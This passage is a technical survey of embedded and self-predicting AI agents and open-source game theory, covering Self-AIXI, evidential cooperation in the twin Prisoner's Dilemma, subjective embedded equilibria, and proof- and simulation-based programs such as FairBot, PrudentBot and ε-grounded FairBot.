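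One assumption is that ζ covers Self-AIXI's own policy, which depends on ζ. Catt and colleagues didn't prove that any mixture meets this condition. Wyeth and colleagues satisfy it using their class of strategies for machines that share a reflective oracle, which gives them a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

A second assumption is needed to exclude cases like the following. An agent knows its environment perfectly and cares only about the current day's reward. Each day it can turn left for a reward of 0.6, or turn right and choose between a red door, worth 1, and a blue door, worth nothing. Suppose ζ predicts that after turning right the agent would choose each door with probability 1/2. Turning right then seems worth 0.5, so the agent turns left. It would certainly choose red at the doors, but it never reaches them, so nothing corrects its false belief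 about itself, and it loses 0.4 every day as a result.

Catt and colleagues therefore require, roughly, that the agent's forecast of its own behaviour isn't much further from the best plan after an unusual action than after a usual one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) shows that Solomonoff mixtures violate this condition. It removes the need for the condition by letting the agent plan more steps ahead as time goes on. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a proof that Self-AIXI becomes approximately optimal without the condition. Kim and Lee developed their technique for an agent that acts at random a small, fixed fraction of the time. Such exploration would solve the problem in the example, because the agent would occasionally turn right and learn that it then chooses red.

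### From environments to universes

Self-AIXI updates ζ only on its actions and ξ only on what it observes, so its choices still tell it nothing about the world. The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues have a single mixture, ρ, whose hypotheses are whole universes. A universe λ gives a probability to every sequence of actions a and percepts e, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. It therefore contains both a policy, λ(a | past), and an environment, λ(e | past, a). The agent updates its weights w on the universes after each of its own actions as well as after each percept. Its prediction of the next percept is

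ρ(e | past, a) = Σ w(λ | past, a) × λ(e | past, a).

The action enters this formula twice, through its ordinary effects within a given universe in the second factor and as evidence about which universe the agent is in in the weight. The agent chooses a policy that maximises expected reward under these predictions, which Meulemans and colleagues call an embedded best response. This way of evaluating actions is evidential. A causal version would use the weights w(λ | past), which leave out the action under consideration.

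They prefer the evidential version because it opens new routes to cooperation, and because current sequence-prediction models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. But the evidential version requires ρ to give every action a positive probability after every possible past, since otherwise some predictions are undefined. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this.

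A model of the joint process of agent and environment can describe everything that happens without describing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent observes a hidden bit through noise. One action resets the bit to a fair coin toss, and the other leaves it alone. To predict the results of every possible series of actions, a model must distinguish infinitely many states of belief about the bit, because an agent might leave it alone for any number of turns. But if the agent's controller always resets the bit after at most two such turns, a model with finitely many states predicts everything that actually happens, though not what the agent would observe if it left the bit alone for a third turn.

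### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Under evidential evaluation, an agent should cooperate with its twin when the probability r that their actions match is above 3/4, since cooperating has an expected payoff of 2r and defecting has one of 3 − 2r. If the probability of a match is r_C after cooperating and r_D after defecting, the agent should cooperate when the average of r_C and r_D is above 3/4.

An embedded Bayesian agent can learn these probabilities instead of assuming them. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each gives prior probability α to the other running the same policy as she does, and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior over deterministic policies.

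Let c be her current probability that the other is a copy, and q the probability that an independent opponent would cooperate in this round. Then r_C = c + (1 − c)q and r_D = c + (1 − c)(1 − q), which add up to 1 + c. She therefore cooperates when c is above 1/2, whatever q is.

Now suppose both players really are such agents, with the same prior and the same rule for breaking ties. They always make the same move, though they don't know in advance that they will. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far against an opponent who did the same. After a run of mutual defection, the odds that the other player is a copy are α to (1 − α)m. With α = 0.1 and illustrative values for m, this gives:

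| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Probability of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

Both players cooperate in round 5. The new match is further evidence that they are copies, so they cooperate from then on. If the other player were a program that always defects, the agent would cooperate with it once, earn 0 instead of 1, conclude from the mismatch that the program isn't a copy, and then defect forever.

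Cooperation isn't guaranteed even between copies. Some policies always defect, so m never falls below their total prior weight, m∞. Meulemans and colleagues show that the two agents eventually cooperate if α > m∞/(1 + m∞), and otherwise defect forever. If m∞ is 0.04, α must be above about 0.038 for them to cooperate.

### How a simplicity prior creates the link

In this example the modeller chose α. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favouring short programs would supply such a link by itself, because a universe with two copies of an agent can be described using one program and an instruction to run it twice, while two different agents require two programs. They prove that under Solomonoff's prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

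They measure the link in a universe λ with policy π and environment ν by

S = log( w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ),

which is zero if the agent treats the two as independent. With α = 0.1 and a policy that has prior probability 1/1000, a universe containing two copies of that policy has about 101 times the weight it would have under independence, so S is about 6.7 bits. The bound on the agent's total prediction loss in that universe is lower by the same amount. In a universe with two different policies, the bound is 0.15 bits higher, which is a small price.

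A smaller bound on the loss doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that the linked beliefs predict at least as well as the same beliefs without the link, on average over universes weighted by the agent's own prior. How reassuring this is depends on how good the prior is.

They also suggest that simplicity justifies a large α, because a universe with two identical agents has a description roughly half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is less convincing, since it compares a pair of copies with one particular pair of different agents, whereas α depends on the total weight of all possible different opponents. That total needn't shrink as the agents become more complex. If the instruction to run the program twice takes c more bits than starting a new description, the odds of a copy are only about 1 to 2ᶜ. For the agents to cooperate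 in the example, the chance of a copy has to outweigh m∞, and "always defect" is a very short program too. Which is shorter may depend on the programming language.

### The causal objection

In each universe the agent considers, the other player's move depends only on past rounds. A causal decision theorist will therefore point out that defecting gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating in each of these universes. The agent knows this and cooperates anyway, so it picks the action it believes is worse whichever universe it is in.

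The evidential theorist replies that the objection compares two actions within one universe, even though that universe already includes the agent's policy. If the policies are deterministic and the players are copies, there is no universe in which the agent defects and its copy cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues describe their agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in. The causal theorist can accept this description and still object to acting that way, because the copy's program was fixed before the agent began to deliberate and the agent's choice only reveals what that program is.

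Meulemans and colleagues also appeal to Arif Ahmed's thought experiments, in which causal evaluation leads an agent to make inconsistent choices at different times. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn instead defends cooperation with a theory in which the players' decision processes may be causally connected, so that one player's action is more than just evidence of the other's.

A causal agent can also cooperate because of a false belief. Meulemans and colleagues show that if it gives prior probability α to an environment that copies its current move, and the rest to independent opponents, it cooperates under essentially the same condition on α as the embedded agent. But it believes that its cooperation causes the other's, which is wrong if the two move simultaneously. The embedded agent behaves the same way without this mistake. That helps to defend evidential evaluation against the charge that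 it relies on confusing signs with causes, but none of the theorems settles whether one should act on signs.

### Subjective embedded equilibrium

Nash equilibrium assumes that when one player considers a different action, the others' strategies stay as they are. Meulemans and colleagues need a concept that drops this assumption. In an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, each player i has a policy and a mixture universe ρᵢ such that

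1. the policy is an embedded best response to ρᵢ, and
2. ρᵢ differs by at most ε from the true probability of any event in the actual course of play.

They prove that embedded Bayesian agents who repeat a game forever eventually reach such an equilibrium for any ε > 0, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Each agent must know its own payoffs, see every move and play an exact embedded best response. Its mixture must give positive probability to every possible history and contain a grain of truth about the actual universe, including the agent's own policy. The proof resembles Kalai and Lehrer's. Condition 1 holds by construction, and condition 2 follows because the agent's predictions converge to the truth.

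In an exact equilibrium, ε is zero and a player may be certain not to take some action. Her beliefs about what would happen if she took it are then the limit of her beliefs when the action has a small positive probability. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players give mutual cooperation probability 1 − δ and mutual defection probability δ, and let δ shrink to zero. For every positive δ, each player expects the other to choose the same action she does, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium.

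The only other equilibrium is mutual defection. If a player took both actions with positive probability, condition 2 would require her beliefs about both to match the actual play. Since the players choose independently, she would then expect to earn 1 more by defecting. If one player always cooperated and the other always defected, the cooperator would earn 0, but defecting would earn her at least 1. So in equilibrium, the belief that supports cooperation is always about an action that neither player takes.

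Dependency equilibria, which Spohn introduced in 2003 and which partly inspired this concept, are more permissive. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over the players' actions. Each action with positive probability must have the highest expected payoff for its player, conditional on taking it, and limits again cover the actions with probability zero. This allows the players' actual moves to be correlated. For example, suppose mutual cooperation and mutual defection each have probability 3/8, and the two mismatched outcomes each have probability 1/8. The chance of a match is then 3/4 after either action, so both actions have an expected payoff of 1.5 and the distribution is a dependency equilibrium. It isn't a subjective embedded equilibrium, because players who choose independently can't produce it in a single round.

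### Agreeing about what would happen otherwise

In a subjective equilibrium, the players may disagree about what would follow from actions they don't take. In an embedded equilibrium they agree, because they share a probability distribution over the universes that nature or a designer allows. Meulemans and colleagues call this a dependency distribution. The actual universe must be one of those allowed. To work out what would follow from an action she is certain not to take, a player conditions the dependency distribution on that action. Each player's policy must be a best response under this rule.

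Which outcomes count as embedded equilibria depends on the dependency distribution. If it allows only universes in which both players are copies of each other, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If it keeps the other players' policies fixed, the condition reduces to Nash equilibrium. Correlated equilibrium, in which a common signal coordinates the players, doesn't permit cooperation here, because a player who ignores her signal still expects the others to follow theirs.

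Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but some subjective embedded equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium produces. In known repeated games, Kalai and Lehrer could turn any subjective equilibrium into a Nash equilibrium with the same play, but this result has no counterpart for embedded agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence to an approximate embedded equilibrium under the added condition that all agents have the same mixture.

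### The reflective universal inductor

The convergence theorems assume that the agents' mixtures cover universes containing agents that use those same mixtures. An ordinary Solomonoff mixture over sequences of actions and percepts doesn't cover such universes. In 2025, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter used one for an agent called Joint AIXI. They showed that the agent fails to learn from some uncomputable sequences because it lies outside its own hypothesis class.

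Meulemans and colleagues give two solutions. The first describes universes as machines that consult a reflective oracle. The second replaces that oracle with a new one, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about a single mixture.

1. Encode actions and percepts as bits, so that a machine with no input can produce a whole history.
2. Let the machines consult an oracle, and let ρ be the average of their output distributions under a fixed prior.
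3. Require the oracle to answer questions of the form "is ρ's probability that the next bit is b, given the bits x so far, above p?"

The oracle's answers depend on ρ, and ρ depends on the machines that use those answers. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some oracle makes the two consistent.

For machines that run forever, a reflective oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs, while the inductor leaves it unassigned, as Solomonoff's mixture does. The inductor's approach is neater, but the choice makes little difference to an agent whose actual universe never stops producing output, because the guarantees on its predictions hold either way.

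The inductor also has limitations. All agents that use it must have the same prior, whereas those that share a reflective oracle may have different ones. A machine must also fix a maximum number of oracle calls before producing each bit. This rules out planning over an unlimited future, so the agents plan a finite number of steps ahead and rely on ρ's prediction of their own behaviour after that. If they look further ahead and calculate more accurately as time goes on, they still converge to an approximate subjective equilibrium.

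### Beliefs that are never tested

Suppose an embedded Bayesian agent with α = 0.6 plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that always cooperates. Her probability that the program is a copy of her starts above 1/2, so she cooperates in the first round. The program cooperates too, and the match makes her more confident that it is a copy. She goes on cooperating and earns 2 in every round, although she could earn 3 by defecting. Her predictions are correct in every round, and her mixture contains a grain of truth, because it gives positive weight to a universe in which both players always cooperate. But she wrongly believes that the program would defect if she did, and this belief keeps her from defecting, which is the only way she could discover the error.

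The reverse mistake is also stable. If α is too small, two real copies defect forever and never find out that they would have cooperated together. Having the same prior doesn't help, since agents that agree about untaken actions can still be wrong about them.

If the agents don't know their payoffs, subjective equilibrium excludes almost nothing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, one player may keep cooperating with a player who always defects, and earn 0, because she believes that defecting would also earn 0. Self-prediction doesn't cause this problem, since the same result holds for subjective equilibria of ordinary Bayesian agents, but it doesn't solve it either.

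Thompson sampling corrects such beliefs for ordinary agents, but Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting it to embedded agents for future work. The obvious adaptation, in which the agent draws one universe and plays the best response to the environment in it, would undo the cooperation. The draw fixes the other player's policy, so in a game where only the current round matters, defecting is the best response in every universe the agent could draw, including those where the other player is a copy of the agent.

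## Predicting another program by proof

Agents that learn from past moves may need many rounds to find out whether another player reasons as they do. Programs that can read each other's source code could in principle know this before the first move. If each program runs the other to predict it, neither will halt. But a program can instead search for a proof of what the other will do, and a proof needn't repeat every step of the other's computation.

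### Program games and exact copies

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action, and the actions determine the payoffs as usual. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither player would gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

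In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to any move. But when players submit programs that read each other's code, "always defect" isn't the best response to every program, because submitting different code may change the other program's move.

The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 2 each. If a player submits any other program against CliqueBot, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had already described such a program, Howard in 1988 and McAfee in a paper that *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) dates to 1984.

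CliqueBot's weakness is that two copies will defect against each other if their code differs by even a comment. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to a war between cliques. A player could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to cooperate with, but she would have to do all the reasoning about those programs herself.

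FairBot is a more flexible program that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. If what PA proves about programs is true, FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

A real program that searches through all proofs never stops if the proof it is looking for doesn't exist. Barasz and colleagues therefore first treat agents as formulas of arithmetic, each true of the opponents it cooperates with and false of the rest.

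Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Mutual defection also looks consistent, since each FairBot waits for a proof about the other and one might expect neither to find any. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, put a version of the problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either guessed wrong at first or gave an invalid argument.

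### Löb's theorem

The theorem states that if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

The sentence □φ → φ means that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this sentence only when it also proves φ. If φ is the false equation 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that PA doesn't prove 0 = 1, which is to say that PA is consistent. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

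The proof uses three facts about provability, which hold for all sentences φ and χ:

- (a) If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- (b) PA ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- (c) PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

It also uses the diagonal lemma, which does for sentences what Kleene's theorem does for programs. The lemma guarantees a sentence ψ such that PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). In effect, ψ says "if PA proves this sentence, then φ". Now suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Then it also proves each of the following:

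1. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from the definition of ψ by (a) and (b).
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 1 by (b).
3. □ψ → □φ, from line 2, because □ψ implies □□ψ by (c).
4. □ψ → φ, from line 3 and the assumption.
5. ψ, because line 4 is equivalent to ψ.
6. □ψ, from line 5 by (a).
7. φ, from lines 4 and 6.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

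1. The second FairBot cooperates if PA proves A, and the first cooperates if PA proves B. PA can verify this from their code, so it proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of A and a proof of B. So PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same source code or be written in the same language. They can also search for proofs in different systems, as long as those systems have enough in common to carry out the argument.

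The argument also doesn't use the payoffs. The outcome depends on which action the programs take when they find a proof. For example, a program could defect if PA proves that its opponent defects, and cooperate otherwise. By the same reasoning with the actions exchanged, two of these programs defect against each other, even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot.

Critch imagines two FairBots that run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. A causal decision theorist may object that neither printout affects the other, so either program would seem to do better by printing "defect". Critch replies that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. The two views agree about which program a player should submit, because her choice affects what the other program reads. They differ only for a program that evaluates its own actions while it runs,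 which FairBot doesn't do.

### Computing outcomes level by level

FairBot belongs to a class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. Write X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y". A modal agent chooses its move by a formula about what its opponent does against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. The formula may use "and", "or", "not" and □, but every statement about the opponent has to be inside a □. FairBot's formula is

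FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

When two modal agents meet, their formulas refer to each other. The resulting equations have exactly one solution, by a result in provability logic, the study of the general laws of □. One finds the solution by evaluating each formula at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. □φ is true at a level if φ is true at every lower level, so every □φ is true at level 0, which has no levels below it. The values eventually stop changing, and the final ones show what the agents do.

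For example, DefectBot doesn't cooperate with FairBot at any level. □DB(FB) is therefore true at level 0 and false from level 1 on, so FairBot defects. With two FairBots, □FB(FB) is true at level 0, which makes it true at level 1 and at every level after that, so they cooperate.

FairBot earns only 2 against CooperateBot, when it could safely earn 3. PrudentBot corrects this. It cooperates with X if

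- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot,

where PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. Its formula is

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) and □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)),

where ⊥ stands for a contradiction and ¬ for "not". Since □⊥ is true only at level 0, the second condition ignores what X does at that level.

When PrudentBot plays FairBot, PrudentBot's second condition always holds, because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only at level 0. The two programs' choices therefore satisfy PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB) and FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB). PB(FB) and FB(PB) are both true at level 0, therefore at level 1, and so on, so the two programs cooperate. When PrudentBot plays CooperateBot, the second condition fails from level 2 on, because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 1, so PrudentBot defects from level 2 on.

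| Level | FairBot's move against DefectBot | PrudentBot's move against CooperateBot | PrudentBot's move against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | C |
| 2 and above | D | D | C |

The same method gives every outcome among the four programs. The row program's move comes first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
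| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

If each program plays once against each of the four, CooperateBot earns 4 in total, DefectBot 6, FairBot 7 and PrudentBot 8.

PrudentBot needs the stronger system for its second condition. A proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot must show that PA doesn't prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't show this without proving its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against FairBot and copies of itself.

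A modal agent that cooperates with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot also has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose an agent checks only its opponent's move against it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates in return, and so makes the same move as CooperateBot. The agent therefore has to cooperate with both.

Barasz and colleagues argue that FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, is not a virtue. They give the example of someone with a cold, who can stay at home or go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, yet nobody would spread the virus in return for its not mutating. If she cared about the virus's welfare, they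 add, her payoffs would be different and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Searching only short proofs

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch's version of FairBot looks only for proofs of at most k symbols and defects if it finds none. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call it DUPOC (now also DupocBot), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart is CUPOD (now also CupodBot), for "cooperate unless proof of defection". If the proof system proves only truths, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, and CupodBot never exploits an opponent.

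The value of k can decide the outcome. With k = 10, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With k = 1 billion, it finds a proof and defects.

□ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most k symbols, and p(k) is a statement about the number k, such as "two copies of DupocBot with bound k cooperate". By a simplified form of Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, if the system proves "for every k, □ₖp(k) → p(k)", it also proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its copy cooperates, so the condition holds, and two copies cooperate once k is large enough.

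The proof follows the same steps as Löb's while keeping track of lengths. It fits within the bound because the system can prove p(k) for all large k in a single proof of fixed length N. Applying that proof to a particular k only requires writing k down, which takes about log k symbols. Critch estimates the total at 2N + log k plus a constant, which is much less than k when k is large. If N were a million, the proof for k = 3 million would need little more than 2 million symbols.

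Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs with different bounds on proof length. Two such programs cooperate if each searches far enough, allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code, and cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. CliqueBot, in contrast, can't cooperate with any program that differs from it.

Levine's list includes the open problem of how large k must be. Finding an explicit threshold also requires showing that the proof system can itself verify that k eventually exceeds the proof lengths needed, a step missing from Critch's argument.

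### Exchanging cooperation and defection

Critch and colleagues list ten open problems, one of which is what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) answers this question for a specific proof system, S. Earlier work had only listed properties that a suitable system should have. S consists of PA, two constants c and d for the two actions, and an axiom that either c = 0 and d = 1, or c = 1 and d = 0. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

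1. Exchange c and d everywhere in a proof. The result is again a proof, and has the same length, because the axioms of PA don't mention c or d, and S includes the extra axiom in both forms.
2. Exchange the two actions everywhere in DupocBot's code, including the statement it tries to prove. The result is CupodBot.
3. So if both programs have the same bound k, either both find the proofs they are looking for or neither does.
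4. If both did, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. This is impossible, because no opponent can exploit DupocBot.
5. So neither finds a proof. DupocBot defects and earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates and earns 0.

The result holds for every k. DupocBot would have cooperated if it had proved that CupodBot would. CupodBot does cooperate, but S has no proof of this with k symbols or fewer.

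Step 3 depends on how sentences in S refer to programs. If the sentences used ordinary code numbers, exchanging c and d would leave the numbers unchanged, and a sentence about DupocBot wouldn't become one about CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give programs names that contain c and d. They don't show that the outcome is the same in systems without such names.

They verified their results in Lean 4, a programming language whose core program checks every step of a proof. The code has about 159,000 lines, but a reader who trusts Lean and an existing library of logic needs to check only ten definitions to trust the results. They also proved the bounded form of Löb's theorem for S without Critch's assumption that the system can verify a proof of length n with another proof whose length is proportional to n. They proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough.

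The same work corrects an example from Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". For large k, the program defects against everyone, including CooperateBot, with which Critch and colleagues had said it cooperates. Any proof that the program defects also proves the conditional, because its "if" part is then false. Finding such a proof would therefore make the program defect, and by Löb's theorem this means that it does defect. Similar proofs can mislead programs that compare their own possible actions.

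### Proving that a search fails

Duclaux and colleagues examine all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with itself, and determine the outcomes of 69. The outcomes of the other nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search fails.

In one case, DupocBot meets a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent is CupodBot. It finds no such proof, since DupocBot isn't CupodBot, so the program cooperates. But to cooperate in return, DupocBot has to prove in at most k symbols that the program's search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing.

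Such a proof may be longer than k symbols. Suppose a program searches for a proof in S, of at most k symbols, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So it finds none and defects. The statement that it defects is true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer.

For any particular n, S can prove that no proof of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction. Nobody knows whether S can do this with a proof of about n symbols. If DupocBot finds the proof it needs in the unsettled pairings, then a proof of that length exists.

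PrudentBot has the same problem. Its original version uses the stronger system PA+1 to show that certain searches fail. Duclaux and colleagues define a bounded PrudentBot that uses S for both conditions, with the same bound k. This program cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copies if S can prove with short enough proofs that searches fail, and otherwise defects against them. Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to bounded programs with the right parameters. That may still be true if the second search has a larger bound than the first, but it doesn't follow from Löb's theorem alone.

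### Search costs and unsound systems

Critch and colleagues' programs search for proofs by trying every string in alphabetical order. With 50 possible characters, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, and useful proofs are far longer. Critch and colleagues expect their results to apply to provers that search more cleverly, but even those need opponents whose code is suited to proof. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) point out in *Parametric Open Source Games* that most such models are symbolic, while modern learning systems are usually continuous functions of many numbers. In other approaches to program games, the programs run one another, with some device to stop the infinite regress, or observe only part of the opponent.

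FairBot's safety also depends on its proof system. Suppose a version of FairBot uses PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, this system is also consistent, but the new axiom is false. An opponent that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1 will then always defect. This FairBot still "proves" that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and earns 0. The person who submits a FairBot therefore has to trust its proof system, and by Löb's theorem the system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

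In matching pennies, proof search avoids contradiction but doesn't lead to an equilibrium. Suppose the row program shows heads if PA proves that the column program does, and tails otherwise. The column program can show heads if PA is consistent, and tails if it isn't. Since PA is consistent, the column program shows heads, but PA can't prove this, so the row program shows tails and loses. A row program that used PA+1 would win, but the column player could answer with a program that shows heads if PA+1 is consistent. This escalation continues through stronger proof systems, as it did through stronger oracles.

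### Many equilibria and no best program

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma when players can choose programs that cooperate by proof. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching alone.

If programs may randomise, as Tennenholtz allowed, there are many more equilibria. Suppose two programs recognise each other's exact code, and the first then always cooperates while the second cooperates with probability 0.6. Against any other code, both defect. The first player earns 1.2 on average and the second 2.4. Neither could earn more than 1 by submitting a different program, so this is also an equilibrium. In the same way, the players can sustain any pair of average payoffs that they can reach by randomising independently, as long as each gets more than 1.

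Proof-based programs can also fail to coordinate. Suppose the two friends who want only to eat together use DupocBot and CupodBot, with "cooperate" meaning North and "defect" meaning South. If both use DupocBot with a large enough bound, they meet at North, and if both use CupodBot, they meet at South. But if one uses DupocBot and the other CupodBot, the first goes South and the second goes North, so the friends miss each other even though each program can read the other's code perfectly. Barasz and colleagues leave open how such programs should choose among several good outcomes.

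There is also no best program to submit. For any program X, some opponent cooperates with every program except X, so another program does better against that opponent. This is still true if the players are restricted to modal agents, because for any two modal agents that behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. For instance, Barasz and colleagues' TrollBot cooperates with a program if and only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot earn 1.

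Barasz and colleagues doubt that one would often meet a TrollBot in practice, but they found no precise way to exclude such opponents. A more ordinary obstacle is an opponent that would cooperate but is too complicated for one's proof system to prove that it will. They describe a series of FairBot-like programs that rely on stronger and stronger systems. They report, without giving the proof, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with every program past some point in the series.

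## Predicting another program by running it or observing part of it

Running an opponent's program is a more direct way to predict it than searching for a proof, and it works even on programs too complicated to prove anything about. But two programs that run each other never halt. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoided this by having the program sometimes act without running its opponent.

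### Stopping at random

Oesterheld's program, the ε-grounded FairBot, works as follows.

1. With a small probability ε, it cooperates at once.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against itself and makes the same move.

When two copies meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each program in this chain has a probability ε of ending it, so the chain ends with probability 1, after 1/ε programs on average. With ε = 0.1, the average is 10, and about 1% of chains contain more than 44 programs. The last program cooperates and every other program makes the same move as the one it ran, so both players always cooperate.

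The random stop also determines the outcome. If two programs only copied each other, any shared probability of cooperation would be consistent. If two grounded FairBots cooperate with probabilities p and q, then p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the only solution is p = q = 1. A program that got q from a reflective oracle instead of a simulation would need ε for the same reason.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulated move in place of the opponent's last move. He uses the same substitution to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs that play a single round.

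### Checking the equilibrium

Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability x against grounded FairBot. The simulated opponent receives the same input as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability x, and grounded FairBot cooperates with probability y = ε + (1 − ε)x. The opponent earns 2y from cooperating and 2y + 1 from defecting, so on average it earns

2y + 1 − x = 1 + 2ε + x(1 − 2ε).

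If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's expected payoff increases with x, so its best reply is always to cooperate, which earns 2. If ε is above 1/2, grounded FairBot cooperates so often regardless of what the opponent does that the best reply is always to defect. This threshold depends on the payoffs, and is 2/3 for the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

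Unlike FairBot, grounded FairBot can be exploited a little. With ε = 0.1, it earns 0.9 on average against DefectBot, which earns 1.2. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises grounded FairBot's average to 0.99, but when it plays a copy of itself, the average chain then has 100 programs. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the program in five lines of Python and notes that it may take a long time to run.

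Simulation also works in matching pennies, where proof search failed. Suppose the row program shows heads with probability 0.1 and otherwise simulates the column program and copies its move. The column program shows tails with probability 0.1 and otherwise simulates the row program and plays the opposite move. The row program then shows heads with overall probability 0.503, and the column program with probability 0.448. This is nearly an equilibrium, because neither player could gain more than 0.004 by submitting any other program that halts. It doesn't require a shared oracle.

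### Robustness to different programs

Grounded FairBot responds only to what its opponent does, so it treats two programs that behave alike in the same way. It also cooperates with DupocBot, by an argument from Löb's theorem. If DupocBot finds a proof that grounded FairBot cooperates, it cooperates too. If DupocBot cooperates, so does grounded FairBot, whether it acts at once or copies. A proof that grounded FairBot cooperates would therefore make itself true, so such a proof exists. (The argument ignores limits on proof length.)

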